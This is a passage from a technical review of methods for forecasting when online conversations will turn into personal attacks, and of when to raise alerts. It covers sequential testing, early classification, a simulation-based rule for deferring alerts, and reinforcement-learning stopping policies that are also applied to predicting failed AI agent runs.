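This change affects both alerting now and waiting. An alert now is worth less if the attack comes in the next message, so less is lost by waiting. But waiting also uses up a message of lead time, so an alert after the next reply may also come just before an attack. The net effect depends on when the later attacks arrive.

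| Benefit of an alert | Case one: alert now | Case one: wait | Case two: alert now | Case two: wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10 | 2.0 | **3.5** | **2.0** | 1.5 |
| 4 at the last minute; later attacks at least three messages away | 1.4 | **3.5** | 0.2 | **1.5** |
| 4 at the last minute; later attacks exactly two messages away | **1.4** | 1.1 | **0.2** | 0.0 |

If the later attacks are at least three messages away, the system should wait in both cases. In case two, half of the coming attacks would arrive too soon for an alert to help much, so missing them loses little. If the later attacks are exactly two messages away, the system should alert now in both cases, because waiting would make every useful alert a last-minute one.

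An earlier alert is therefore not always better, even when alerts become less useful as the event nears. To account for that decline, a system needs to estimate when the event will happen as well as whether it will.

### Sequential testing

Statisticians have studied when to stop collecting evidence since the 1940s, when Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test. It applies when one of two hypotheses is true and the observer can keep taking observations. After each one, the observer calculates how much better the first hypothesis explains the data than the second:

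$$\Lambda_n=\frac{P(x_1,\dots,x_n\mid H_1)}{P(x_1,\dots,x_n\mid H_0)}$$

The observer accepts $H_1$ if this ratio rises above an upper threshold, accepts $H_0$ if it falls below a lower one, and otherwise takes another observation. Thresholds of about 19 and 1/19 keep both error rates near 5%.

The thresholds stay the same throughout because the ratio contains everything relevant to the decision. Observations are independent, each adds the same penalty, and another is always available, so an observer with a ratio of 5 is in the same position after three observations as after thirty.

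Conversations don't meet these assumptions. Each message depends on the ones before it, and the conversation may end after any of them. Suppose each message doubled the likelihood ratio in favor of derailment, starting from 1. The ratio would be 16 after four messages and 32 after five, so the test would need five messages to pass the threshold of 19, but the original Wikipedia conversations average 4.6 comments. Wald's hypotheses are also fixed before the first observation, whereas a conversation's outcome may depend on a reply that nobody has written yet.

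Later research relaxed some of these assumptions. *Early Classification of Time Series* (Renault, Bondu and colleagues, 2024) mentions an extension to dependent observations whose guarantees hold only as the number of observations grows without limit. *Grab It Before It's Gone* (Campbell, Gaitsgori and colleagues, 2025) traces the field from Wald onwards and notes that most of it still assumes the observer has unlimited time.

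### Quickest detection

Albert Shiryaev studied a different problem in the 1960s. A process starts out normal and changes at some unknown moment, as when a machine develops a fault. The observer wants to raise an alarm soon after the change without raising many false ones. If $\tau$ is the time of the alarm and $\theta$ the time of the change, the aim is to minimise

$$P(\tau<\theta)+c\,E[\max(0,\tau-\theta)]$$

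where *c* is the cost of each step of delay. Let $\pi_n$ be the probability, given the observations so far, that the change has already happened. If the chance of a change is $\rho$ at each step, this probability rises to $\pi_n+(1-\pi_n)\rho$ before the next observation, and Bayes' rule then adjusts it for what the observation shows. When $\rho$ is constant and the observations are independent apart from the change, the best rule raises an alarm as soon as $\pi_n$ reaches a fixed threshold.

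An alarm before the change counts as false in this method, but in derailment forecasting an alert is useful only if it comes before the attack. A designer could still apply the method by treating the change as a hidden shift that precedes the attack, such as the moment a participant loses patience, and detecting that shift to forecast the attack.

The fixed threshold would still work after this adaptation only if the shift were permanent, the chance of an attack after it were the same at every message, and nothing else changed as the conversation went on. The system would then need to know only the probability of the shift. But the shift isn't permanent in conversations that grow tense and then recover.

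### Early classification of time series

Early classification comes closer to the forecasting task because it deals with dependent observations and puts an explicit price on delay. A system receives a series of measurements one at a time and must assign the series to a class before the end. Renault and colleagues define the cost of predicting class $\hat y$ at time *t*, when the true class is *y*, as

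$$C_m(\hat y\mid y)+C_d(t)$$

The first term penalizes a wrong classification and the second penalizes delay. In most of this research, every series has the same known length, *T*, and the system must answer by time *T*.

Some methods use only the current prediction. The simplest waits until the probability of the most likely class crosses a threshold. Others try to predict the effect of waiting. Economy estimates the expected cost at each future step and answers when no later step has a lower expected cost. Calimera predicts the difference between the cost of answering now and the lowest cost it could reach later. These methods approximate the comparison in the equation for $V_k$.

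Renault and colleagues compared methods on 77 datasets, with all errors equally costly and the cost of delay rising steadily. Surprisingly, the methods that look ahead did not win outright. The best group consisted of two that look ahead, Economy and Calimera, and two that don't, the plain threshold and Stopping Rule, which combines the current probabilities with the time elapsed.

They then penalized a missed anomaly 100 times as heavily as a false alarm and let the penalty for delay grow exponentially. Economy did best overall on the 34 datasets in this test, with Stopping Rule close behind. The plain threshold dropped out of the leading group but still did surprisingly well. The researchers point out that the delay penalty became large only after about 60% of the series, and the threshold had usually triggered by then.

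This is weak evidence for using a fixed threshold in conversations. In the benchmark, the penalty for delay depended only on the time, and nothing could cut a series short. In the two-case example, the two prefixes are the same length, but waiting is much riskier after one of them because an attack is three times as likely to come next.

Knowing the length also matters for statistical guarantees. *Early Time Classification with Accumulated Accuracy Gap Control* (Ringel, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) sets thresholds that limit how often an early answer is wrong when the answer from the full sequence would have been right. The method was tested on multiple-choice questions about long documents, with a limit of 10%. A version that controlled only the average rate met the limit overall but exceeded it among the documents where it stopped early. A stricter version kept the rate below 10% among its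 early stops too.

The first result is a useful warning that a good average can hide a poor record among the earliest alerts. But its guarantee does not transfer, because it compares early answers with the answer the system would give after seeing the full input, and in a derailed conversation the full input includes the attack.

### When the event ends the chance to act

*Inverse Active Sensing* (2020) states that a correct decision has no value once the opportunity has closed. Waiting therefore risks losing the whole benefit at once, in addition to any gradual loss from delay.

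Some of the mathematics of sequential selection also applies to alerts. *A Unified Approach for Solving Sequential Selection Problems* (2019) deals with problems such as choosing the best of a series of candidates when the number of candidates is random. While observation continues, the best rule for such a problem is the same as for one with a fixed maximum length and suitably adjusted rewards. The factor $1-r_k$ in the equation for $V_k$ makes a similar adjustment, but in a conversation this factor depends on what people have written.

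Campbell and colleagues solve a model that matches more closely. A reward is either good or bad, and the observer learns which from a noisy signal. The observer can take the reward at any time before a random deadline, when it disappears. The deadline may depend on whether the reward is good. In their example, a company interviews a job candidate, and a strong candidate is likely to accept another offer sooner. In forecasting, a good reward is a conversation that will derail, taking it means raising an alert, and the deadline is the attack.

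The best rule is to take the reward when the probability that it is good first reaches a threshold that changes over time. This probability comes from the signal alone, and the model accounts separately for the chance that the reward is already gone. The threshold is never below break-even, because below that point taking the reward has a negative expected value. It may be well above break-even while there is still something to learn. Under some further assumptions, it reaches break-even at the end of a fixed horizon, when waiting has no value left.

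*Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses* (2026) also finds that the best threshold for a single stream of evidence varies over time when the last observation is fixed in advance. In that problem, though, the best rule never stops at the deadline, presumably because the goal is to stop early. The best threshold near the end therefore depends on whether a last-minute alert still has value.

Campbell and colleagues also show that rejecting a reward early has no benefit. Likewise, a system gains nothing by declaring a conversation safe while it is still running, so Wald's lower threshold disappears. It returns only if the system earns something for a verdict of "safe", as in an example from *Stopping problems with an unknown state* (2022). In that example, the observer must identify which of two states holds, the process can end in only one of them, and the best rule is expected to have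 two thresholds.

In Campbell and colleagues' model, the deadline depends on whether the reward is good but not on the signal's random fluctuations. Two observers who assign the same probability to the reward being good at the same time should always do the same thing, so we cannot use the model to distinguish case one from case two.

Alaa and van der Schaar (2016), in *Balancing Suspense and Surprise*, drop this restriction. Their decision-maker tries to predict an adverse event, such as a hospital patient's sudden deterioration, and loses the chance once it happens. The latest reading affects both the probability of the event and how soon it is likely to come. They conclude that the best action depends on the time, the current belief and the latest reading, which formalizes the two-case example. With the same belief at the same time, a doctor might keep observing a patient whose latest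 reading is reassuring but act at once if the reading suggests that danger is near.

Their decision-maker also incurs a penalty for each observation and chooses when to make the next one. In one illustration, a first observation is most informative at time 42, but if the event is going to happen, there is a 50% chance that it has already happened by then. It may be better to observe earlier and learn less. A system that reads every message doesn't choose when to observe, but it faces the same trade-off between learning more and running out of time.

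Two of the paper's formulas need correcting before anyone uses them. The printed threshold for predicting the event has its two penalties swapped, so a larger penalty for a miss would make the system slower to predict. The decision-maker's belief in a coming event also stays the same on average over time, rather than falling as the paper concludes. It falls while nothing happens, because each uneventful period is some evidence of safety, but it jumps to 1 when the event occurs, and those jumps offset the declines. The paper's conclusion that the latest reading matters does not depend on either mistake.

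No one appears to have derived an optimal rule for real conversations, where the next-message risk, the chance of recovery and the remaining length all depend on what people write. The theory supports comparing the value of alerting now with the value of waiting, and using a threshold that changes with the situation, but it does not provide the probabilities needed for that comparison.

### Costs that change after deployment

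*B* and *F* may change once a system is running. If half of a forum's moderators leave, each false alert takes up a larger share of the remaining moderators' time. If *F* rises from 10 to 20 while *B* stays at 10, the break-even threshold rises from 50% to 67%.

In *Early Classification of Time Series in Non-Stationary Cost Regimes* (2026), Renault, Cornuéjols and colleagues tested how well early classifiers cope when the weight on errors relative to delay changes. They used 20,000 artificial series, each with the outline of a digit hidden at a random position. The classifier stayed fixed after training, and only the rule for when to answer could adapt. In one test the weight on errors suddenly dropped from 0.8 to 0.4, making delay more important. In another it fell gradually from 1 to 0.1 and then returned.

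A threshold rule that gave all past results equal weight adapted poorly, while a version that gradually reduced the weight of older results did much better. Economy was among the best methods. It takes the current costs as an input, so it can adjust as soon as somebody supplies new ones, but it does not learn from feedback after deployment.

Economy did worse when the penalty for an error varied at random from one series to the next, because the last known penalty was of little use for predicting the next one. The best methods in that test were a version of Calimera and a reinforcement-learning method, which learns from the penalties its own decisions incur. The Calimera version had slightly lower losses, but it has to see the rest of each series after it has answered.

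That requirement is a problem for alerts because if a moderator steps in after an alert and calms the argument, nobody can observe how the conversation would have gone otherwise. The reinforcement-learning method needs only the messages up to its decision, but it still has to learn whether the decision was right, which a successful intervention also hides.

A forum's language can change, as well as its rules. Renault and Cornuéjols (2026), in *End-to-end Early Classification of Time Series in Non-Stationary Environments*, give the example of toxic content on social media, which may shift during an election. They kept the costs fixed and changed the data, again using artificial series. They mainly asked whether a system adapts better when it learns to classify and to time its answer together than when a separate part is trained for each.

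Joint learning had the lowest total cost in all four tests, though the best joint method varied. When the informative part of the series moved gradually from the beginning to the end, the researchers' joint method had a total cost of 16.2, compared with 29.0 and 31.9 for two systems with separate parts. When noise increased, the gap was much smaller, with a total cost of 36.2 for joint learning and 37.9 for the better of those two systems.

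The fourth test repeatedly redefined the classes, much as a forum might rewrite its rules on harassment. An older joint method did best, with a cost of 25.8. The researchers' own method had a cost of 33.0, slightly worse than using separate parts, and it answered earlier and earlier as the test went on.

The two studies favour different designs. Keeping the risk estimate separate from the costs lets a moderator change *F* without retraining, while joint learning seems to cope better when the data change. Neither study used real conversations, and Renault and Cornuéjols leave changing costs in jointly trained systems to future work.

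## Holding back an alert when the conversation may recover

Tense conversations often recover. Among the Wikipedia conversations that their models and human readers had misjudged, Zhang and colleagues found some that seemed headed for an attack but stayed civil because somebody kept a level head or tried to make amends. *Conversational Resilience* covers 239,000 conversations from eight large Reddit forums and reports that more than half continued after the first adverse event. Those conversations did not necessarily calm down, but a conversation that continues can still recover, so there is often a reason to wait before raising an alert.

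A system with a fixed threshold can't account for the chance that a conversation will recover. It alerts as soon as the estimated risk crosses the threshold, even if the next comment turns out to be an apology. Kim and colleagues therefore use one part of the system to estimate the risk and another to decide whether to alert. The second part may wait for another message even when the estimate is above the threshold, which they call deferral. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026) makes a similar split for AI assistants and agents, partly so that an operator can get earlier alerts, or fewer false ones, without retraining anything.

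### How people handle the task

Before designing the decision component, Kim and colleagues had nine student volunteers play the forecasting task as a game. The volunteers saw a ChangeMyView conversation one comment at a time, and after each comment they could reveal the next one or guess that the conversation would go awry. They were correct if they guessed before the attack appeared in a derailing conversation, or reached the end of a calm one without guessing.

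After four practice conversations, each volunteer played two rounds of ten conversations, half of which ended in an attack. They learned after each conversation whether they had been right, and compared scores between rounds. Both rounds drew on the same 84 conversations, but nobody saw the same one twice.

In the first round the volunteers had an accuracy of 62.2%, a recall of 48.9% and a false positive rate of 24.4%. In the second, recall rose to 55.6% and the false positive rate fell to 15.6%, which gives an accuracy of 70%. Gemma2 9B, the most accurate model in the 2025 benchmark, had a similar accuracy on the same conversations and a false positive rate of 36.2%. The volunteers raised far fewer false alarms than the model, but they missed almost half of the attacks even in the second round, and their correct alerts came later.

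Each round had 90 judgements, 45 of them on calm conversations, so the two false positive rates correspond to 11 false alarms in the first round and 7 in the second. A difference of four false alarms is weak evidence that people learn caution with practice. The evidence for a gap between people and the model is stronger. If we treat the judgements as independent, the 95% interval around the second-round rate runs from about 8% to 29%, below the model's 36.2%, although the model's figure is also based on only about forty calm conversations.

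The 70% accuracy is close to the 72% in Zhang and colleagues' earlier test. But that test was easier, because readers knew that exactly one of the two conversations would derail and the researchers took the majority vote of three readers.

### Caution or foresight

Kim and colleagues checked whether the volunteers simply needed more tension than the model before alerting. They looked up the model's risk estimate at each alert and found that the volunteers alerted when the estimated risk was lower, on average, than when the model did (0.61 compared with 0.72).

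Kim and colleagues then looked at the comment after each trigger. The model's estimate fell after 61% of its own triggers, but after only 24% of the volunteers' triggers. They conclude that people hold back selectively, when they sense that the tension is about to pass, and are not more cautious in general.

Both comparisons are weaker than they look. The model triggers only when its estimate is above the threshold, so its average of 0.72 comes entirely from high scores. The volunteers never saw those scores, and anyone who judges tension differently from the model will sometimes alert when its score is low, however cautious they are. The volunteers' lower recall and later alerts are what one would expect from general caution.

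The falling estimates have a similar problem. Part of any sudden rise in an estimate is error, so an estimate that has just jumped tends to drop back. This affects the model's triggers more than the volunteers', because the model triggers on the jump. Kim and colleagues also left out triggers where the next comment was the attack or the end of the conversation. In the remaining cases, even a perfectly calibrated estimate should drift down, because the next comment could have been the attack and was not.

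A fairer comparison looks only at the model's false alarms. The estimate fell after 71.6% of them, and after 78.6% of those where a volunteer chose to wait at the same point. We would expect a difference in this direction if people foresee recoveries, but in a sample this small, a few conversations could account for the seven-point gap. The experiment gave the researchers a good idea for a decision rule, and they tested separately, on far more data, whether the rule works.

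### The deferral rule

The rule does nothing until the risk estimate passes $T$, the threshold at which a standard system would alert. Before deciding whether to alert, the new system has a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, write ten plausible next replies. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on ChangeMyView conversations so that it would write like the forum's users. Gemma2 then estimates the risk again for each reply, as if someone had posted it.

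A simulated reply counts as calm if it brings the estimate down to the threshold or below. Let $c_k$ be the number of calm replies among the ten. The system follows the rule

$$\text{alert after message }k\text{ if }p_k>T\text{ and }c_k\le\tau$$

where $\tau$ sets how much evidence of recovery the system needs before it will wait. Kim and colleagues use $\tau=7$, so it waits if at least eight replies are calm. Waiting lasts for one comment. When the next real comment arrives, the system estimates the risk again, and if it is still above the threshold, it simulates ten new replies. If the conversation ends first, the system has in effect predicted that it would stay civil.

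The method grew out of research on pivotal moments in crisis counselling, which shows why the rule rescores the replies instead of just measuring how varied they are. Nguyen and colleagues also tried the simpler measure, but a question like "What is your name?" could draw thousands of different answers that all leave the conversation where it was. Counsellors took about 90 seconds to reply when the possible replies were most varied and 88 when they were least varied, a difference that could easily be chance. Only the measure based on rescoring identified moments when counsellors slowed down.

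The real replies at those moments also moved the estimated risk of the person leaving, up or down, much more than replies elsewhere did. This is some evidence that simulated replies can show where a real one might lead, though the same forecasting model scored both.

Nguyen and colleagues use simulations to find moments when the possible replies lead to very different outcomes. The deferral rule from Kim and colleagues waits when nearly all the simulated replies lead to a drop in risk. If five replies were calm and five were tense, the moment might well be pivotal, but the deferral rule would alert at once.

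### What deferral gains and loses

Kim and colleagues tested the rule on the enlarged ChangeMyView set and averaged the results of five runs. They compared it with several alternatives, which are also in the table.

| Method | Accuracy | False positive rate | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 70.9% | 34.3% | 76.1% | 69.1% |
| Deferral rule, $\tau=7$ | 70.9% | 26.7% | 68.4% | 72.1% |
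| Random deferral | 69.4% | 30.2% | 69.0% | 70.0% |
| Deferral when five models disagree | 70.9% | 33.2% | 75.0% | 69.6% |
| Average risk over simulated replies | 70.2% | 36.2% | 76.6% | 68.1% |
| Majority vote of simulated replies | 70.0% | 36.9% | 76.7% | 67.7% |
| Higher threshold, chosen on the test data | 70.0% | 26.7% | 66.8% | 71.5% |

Kim and colleagues correctly describe the result as a substantial reduction in false positives without a loss of accuracy, but recall fell by almost exactly as much as the false positive rate. In 1,000 conversations, half of which derail, the rule would avoid about 38 false alarms and miss about 38 more attacks. Accuracy stays the same because it counts both kinds of error equally.

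Let *B* be the benefit of a timely alert and *F* the harm of a false one. The rule gains about 38*F* and loses about 38*B*, so it is an improvement roughly when *F* is larger than *B*. This may be true for a forum whose moderators are overwhelmed by false alarms. If *B* is three times *F*, the forum would do better without the rule.

Raising the threshold also reduces false alarms, so the last row of the table is the most important comparison. Kim and colleagues chose the fixed threshold whose false positive rate came closest to the rule's. They chose it using the test data, which gave it an advantage it would not have in practice. Its recall was still lower, at 66.8% against 68.4% for the rule. For the same number of false alarms, deferral catches about eight more attacks per 1,000 conversations. This benefit is much smaller than the drop in false positives suggests, but adjusting the threshold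 does not provide it.

Deferral's advantage is small but probably real. Recall varied by several points between the five runs, more than the 1.6-point difference, but both methods used the same five trained models, so much of that variation would affect them alike. Deferral was also more accurate at all nine values of $\tau$ that Kim and colleagues tried, by 0.6 to 1.1 points, although these comparisons are not independent because they share models and conversations.

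The other rows help explain where it comes from. Random deferral ignored the simulated replies and waited as often as the full rule had on the training data. It avoided about 20 false alarms per 1,000 conversations but missed about 35 more attacks, a much worse trade-off. A version of random deferral that waited as often as the full rule did on the *test* data came closer, with 70.2% accuracy. Choosing the right moments to wait therefore helps, but by less than the main comparison implies.

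Delaying an alert when five separately trained models disagreed about the risk made almost no difference. Such disagreement reflects uncertainty about how to score the comments so far. It provides little information about what somebody will write next, which determines whether waiting helps.

The two methods that rely on the simulations alone did worse than the original model, raising more false alarms and catching only slightly more attacks. They can raise an alert while the current estimate is still below the threshold, because the simulated replies may look dangerous. The deferral rule uses the simulations only when the system is about to alert, so it can cancel or delay an alert but not add one.

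### Choosing how readily to wait

Operators can change $\tau$ without retraining either model. A lower value makes the system wait more readily. The table compares some settings with a fixed threshold that gives nearly the same false positive rate.

| $\tau$ | Calm replies needed to wait | Accuracy | False positive rate | Recall | Recall with a matched threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 | 71.2% | 31.5% | 73.9% | 72.5% |
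| 7 | 8 or more | 70.9% | 26.7% | 68.4% | 66.8% |
| 5 | 6 or more | 70.0% | 23.3% | 63.2% | 60.7% |
| 3 | 4 or more | 69.0% | 20.4% | 58.5% | 56.2% |
| 1 | 2 or more | 67.2% | 16.8% | 51.3% | 49.8% |

Waiting only when all ten replies are calm adds the fewest missed attacks per false alarm avoided. Compared with never waiting, it avoids 14 false alarms per 1,000 conversations and misses 11 more attacks. Going from there to $\tau=7$ avoids another 24 false alarms but misses another 27 or 28 attacks. The last step, from $\tau=3$ to $\tau=1$, misses two more attacks for each false alarm it avoids.

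An operator could use these ratios to pick a setting. If *F* and *B* are equal, $\tau=9$ is the best choice in the table, because the step to 7 loses slightly more than it gains. If a false alarm does one and a half times as much harm as a timely alert does good, $\tau=7$ is clearly better than 9, and the step to 5 gains about as much as it loses. These figures assume that half of the conversations derail. On a live site where few do, false alarms make up a much larger share of the alerts.

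With $\tau=1$, the system behaves much like the volunteers in their second round, who had a false positive rate of 15.6% and a recall of 55.6%. The volunteers caught slightly more attacks, but they saw only 84 conversations, too few to show that they were better. The similarity suggests that much of the difference between people and the model came from how each balanced false alarms against missed attacks.

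### The risk of an attack in the next message

The rule counts calm replies but doesn't measure how bad the others are. Suppose eight of ten simulated replies are calm in each of two tense conversations, but the other two are irritable in the first conversation and personal attacks in the second. The system would wait in both, although in the second there may be a one-in-five chance that an attack comes before it can alert.

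The rule can also raise an alert when waiting would be better. In case one of the earlier example, the next reply had only a 45% chance of being calm. Ten simulations would produce four or five calm replies, so with $\tau=7$ the system would alert at once. Waiting was better because the next reply was likely to show whether an alert was needed, which the rule does not take into account.

A designer could fix this by estimating the next-message risk from the same simulations and comparing the expected values of the two options. That would require simulated attacks to appear about as often as real ones and the probabilities to be trustworthy, whereas the present rule depends only on which side of the threshold each estimate falls.

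Kim and colleagues checked whether the system waits at sensible moments. After a deferral, the estimated risk fell 83.5% of the time, compared with 55.3% after the original model's triggers in general. So the simulations help predict whether the next estimate will rise or fall. But like the rule, this check leaves out cases in which the next comment was the attack, where waiting does the most harm.

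They also looked for three-word phrases that distinguished comments after alerts from comments after deferrals. Replies after an alert contained more phrases such as "people like you" and "you sound like", often followed by a judgement of the other person. Replies after a deferral contained more phrases such as "would argue that" and "use the word", as people softened a claim or stayed on the topic by discussing what a term such as "cheating" meant.

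The pattern is plausible, but the lists also contain phrases such as "right to life" and "on the internet", which relate more to the argument's subject than to its tone. When researchers compare thousands of phrases, some will differ between the groups by chance.

### Two threads with the same score

Two ChangeMyView threads show that the rule may have to rely on little information. One is the earlier argument about the Christian God, which ended in an attack. The other, about Leonardo DiCaprio and relationships with large age gaps, stayed civil. The table gives the risk estimate after each comment and how many of the ten simulated replies were calm.

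| Comment | DiCaprio: risk | DiCaprio: calm replies | God: risk | God: calm replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 10 | 0.35 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0 | 0.59 | 1 |
| 3 | **0.65** | 9 | **0.65** | 9 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 7 | 0.47 | 9 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 9 | 0.53 | 8 |

Only the third comment in each thread, in bold, passed the threshold. In the DiCaprio thread, one user had argued that calling something creepy amounts to calling it unacceptable. Another asked whether he really meant that people shouldn't be allowed to call DiCaprio creepy. The question reads like a jab, and a standard system would have alerted. Nine of the ten simulated replies were calm, so the system that used them waited. The first user answered a little sharply, and the other then explained at length that the question was sincere. Kim and colleagues found many similar successes, in which a comment that looked hostile turned out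 to be a misunderstanding or the participants got past it.

In the argument about God, nine simulated replies were again calm after the third comment, so the system waited. The estimate fell to 0.47 after the next comment, as the system had predicted. But when the third speaker dismissed that comment, the estimate rose only to 0.53. It never passed the threshold again, so the system had no second chance to alert before the attack.

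Kim and colleagues think it is unclear whether a good system should have alerted at the third comment or the fifth. They suggest that Gemma2 gave too much weight to the improved tone of most of the fourth comment and too little to the sarcasm at its end. If so, the risk estimate was partly at fault. Such dips in the estimate before an attack are fairly common. Based on the figures Tran and colleagues report, the estimate had dropped back below the threshold by the last comment before about one in six of the attacks that Gemma2 caught.

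At the third comment, the rule has the same inputs for both threads, a risk of 0.65 and nine calm replies, so no value of $\tau$ could have made the system wait in one and alert in the other. Anything that might have distinguished the threads was in the text of the comments or had not happened yet.

In the argument about God, the system started from an estimate of 0.65, but its estimates after the ten simulated replies average 0.50. A well-calibrated starting estimate should match that average, so either the simulated replies were too mild or Gemma2's estimate at the tense moment was too high.

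Both explanations are plausible, since language models tend to avoid writing hostile comments and training on final prefixes introduces bias. The real fourth comment lowered the estimate to 0.47, close to the simulated average, which suggests the second explanation. The same happened in the DiCaprio thread, where the estimate dropped from 0.65 to 0.50. These examples are hand-picked, so they can't settle the question.

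If the estimates are too high at tense moments, some of the benefit of deferral comes from correcting them, and the rule would help less with a better-calibrated model. Testing deferral on a model trained on partial conversations would help separate this correction from the rest of the benefit.

### Why the gain shrinks on Wikipedia

On the Wikipedia set, the fixed threshold had an accuracy of 69.4% and a recall of 75.4%. Deferral lowered accuracy to 69.2% and recall to 71.6%. Kim and colleagues report that the false positive rate fell from 36.7% to 35.3%, but half of the conversations derail, so their accuracy and recall for deferral imply a rate of about 33%. Whichever rate is correct, a different fixed threshold, chosen on the test data, did better than deferral, with an accuracy of 69.5%, a recall of 72.6% and a false positive rate of 33.5%.

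Much of this follows from how Zhang and colleagues filtered the dataset for civility. The rule reduces false alarms by waiting to see whether a conversation recovers, but the filter had removed most of the conversations that did.

In Tran and colleagues' benchmark results, Gemma2's estimate had dropped back below the threshold by the end of the conversation in about half of its false alarms on ChangeMyView, but in just over a fifth on Wikipedia. Most of the Wikipedia false alarms came from estimates that stayed high, and waiting does little to prevent those.

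When the rule did help on Wikipedia, the high estimate could come from a misreading rather than real tension. Two editors disagreed about a new section on Kepler's third law, and one deleted it, adding that he hoped this would not seem confrontational. The estimate rose to 0.53, enough to trigger an alert at the threshold used there. All ten simulated replies were calm, and several thanked him. The real reply conceded that the section might not be generally useful but defended the rest of it, and the conversation stayed civil.

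A designer should check how often arguments on a particular site become heated and then calm down before expecting much from deferring alerts. Both datasets come from English-language communities with their own ways of arguing, and Kim and colleagues warn that a model trained on one community may mistake another's normal disagreements for a sign of trouble. They also want studies with real users before anyone deploys the deferral rule.

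### Looking further ahead or alerting sooner

A rule that simulates only the next reply can miss what happens after it. In the argument about God, a correct forecast of the fourth comment was not enough, because the trouble returned in the fifth and the attack followed. But simulating further ahead quickly takes much more computation. With ten simulated replies at each step, looking two steps ahead produces 100 final replies and looking three steps ahead produces 1,000, all for one tense moment. Kim and colleagues suggest simulating a smaller number of complete conversations instead. This would avoid the branching but depend more heavily on the simulator writing as real people do.

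They also suggest using simulations to alert *before* the estimate reaches the threshold, when the likely replies point to rapid escalation. The two threads show why this would be hard to get right. After the second comment, both had an estimate of 0.59, just under the threshold, and nearly all of the simulated replies pushed it over. In the argument about God, an early alert would have been correct and would have come four comments before the one that the moderator removed, but it would have been a false alarm in the DiCaprio thread, where all ten simulated replies pushed the estimate over the threshold.

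## Learning from past conversations when to alert

The deferral rule needs a designer to decide how many calm replies justify waiting. A program can instead learn from finished conversations when to wait. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the program learns from the scores its decisions receive.

After each message, the program has a *state*, which is all the information it may use, such as the risk estimate, the number of messages so far and a numerical summary of the text. It then chooses between two actions, alerting and waiting. The attempt ends when the program alerts or the conversation ends. The program's score, or *reward*, is higher for a correct decision and lower for a slow one. The program learns a *policy*, which is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

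The program can practise on recorded conversations because waiting for another message does not change the conversation. It can alert after message 5 in one attempt and message 9 in another, and the designer can score both attempts from the known outcome. In many other uses of reinforcement learning, actions change what happens next, so the program needs a simulator or has to make its mistakes in the real world.

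### Sparse and late evidence

*When Evidence is Sparse* applies this approach to five datasets where the event is failure at a task. Three cover customer-support chats, appointment bookings, and conversations in which one person asks another to donate to charity. The other two contain runs by AI agents, which use simulated phone apps in one dataset and do household chores in a text-based world in the other. Each conversation or run has a single label, success or failure.

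The researchers first examined how much of a failed run contributed to the failure. Three language models rated every turn in 100 failed runs from each dataset, on a scale from 1 (no contribution to the failure) to 5 (critical). Turns with a high average rating made up only 4.7% to 11.3% of all turns, depending on the dataset. On average, the first such turn came 59.0% to 83.6% of the way through the run. In one booking dialogue, the two sides spend twenty turns settling the device, the repair and the transport, and the booking fails at the twenty-first, when the time the customer wants is unavailable.

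The exact figures depend on the rule for combining the ratings. If a turn counts as highly relevant when two of the three models rate it 4 or 5, the share rises to between 7.5% and 15.7%, and the first such turn comes after 56% to 75% of the run. One of the researchers also rated 50 runs by hand and found a similar pattern, although the share reached 20% for the app-using agents.

All the raters could see the whole run and knew it had failed, so their ratings show when the failure became obvious in hindsight. A forecaster might find weaker signs of it earlier.

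### Finding the relevant turns from outcomes alone

The researchers start with a model trained on every prefix, as in the earlier experiments with partial conversations. But if most of a failed run looks like a successful one, most of the prefixes labelled "failure" contain nothing that explains the label, and a model with limited data may learn little from them.

The researchers therefore add a second model, based on multiple-instance learning, a method for working out which parts of an example account for its label. For each turn *k*, the model produces a failure score $s_k$ between 0 and 1 and a weight $w_k$. The weights add up to 1, and the prediction for the whole run is the weighted average of the scores:

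$$r=\sum_k w_k s_k$$

Training compares only *r* with the outcome. Putting weight on a repeated error message improves the prediction, while putting it on greetings, which appear in successful and failed runs alike, makes the prediction worse. Over thousands of runs, the weight shifts to the turns that distinguish failure from success.

These weights depend on the whole run, including turns a live system has not seen yet, so another network learns to estimate each turn's weight from the prefix alone. The system multiplies this estimate by the turn's failure score to get the turn's contribution, and keeps the ten largest contributions so far. A final network combines these contributions with the ordinary prefix-based estimate to produce the risk estimate.

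With a simple threshold as the trigger, the combined estimate did 1% to 10% better than the ordinary one on a measure that rewards both accuracy and earliness. Some of this gain may come from using earlier turns. The median support chat has 53 turns, and the ordinary estimate uses only the latest 20, while the ten largest contributions can include a turn from much earlier.

The researchers also tried the turn-level evidence without the ordinary estimate. Its best accuracy was higher than the combined estimate's on all five datasets, at 89.0% compared with 81.3% on the support chats. But alerts based on it came so late that it did worse on the combined measure on every dataset.

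### One policy with an adjustable preference

The policy itself, called α-STOP, learns from a reward much like the cost model of early classification. If it stops after *t* messages, its reward is

$$R=-\Big(\alpha\cdot\text{error}+(1-\alpha)\,\frac{t}{N}\Big)$$

where *error* is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, and *N* is a reference length. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much accuracy matters compared with speed.

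Suppose *N* is 40. With α = 0.8, the penalty is 0.8 for a mistake and 0.05 for waiting ten more messages, so waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a mistake by more than about 6 percentage points. With α = 0.5, the same wait has to lower it by 25 points.

Earlier methods usually learn a separate policy for each preference between speed and caution. α-STOP takes this preference as an input, α, so an operator can later make it faster or more cautious by changing one number. Its other inputs are the risk estimate, the ten contributions, the time and a numerical summary of the recent text. It first learns to imitate a tuned threshold, then trains on recorded runs with many values of α. In every dataset, higher values of α almost always led to later alerts.

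One drawback of this reward for monitoring is that it penalizes waiting even when nothing is wrong. In a calm conversation of 40 messages with α = 0.4, staying silent to the end is penalized 0.6, while a false alert after the first message is penalized only 0.415. A policy that follows this reward closely would alert immediately to avoid the penalty for waiting. The researchers trained mostly with α well above 0.5, where the problem is smaller. A designer who cares about lead time could penalize delay only in conversations where the event occurs.

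### Results against a tuned threshold

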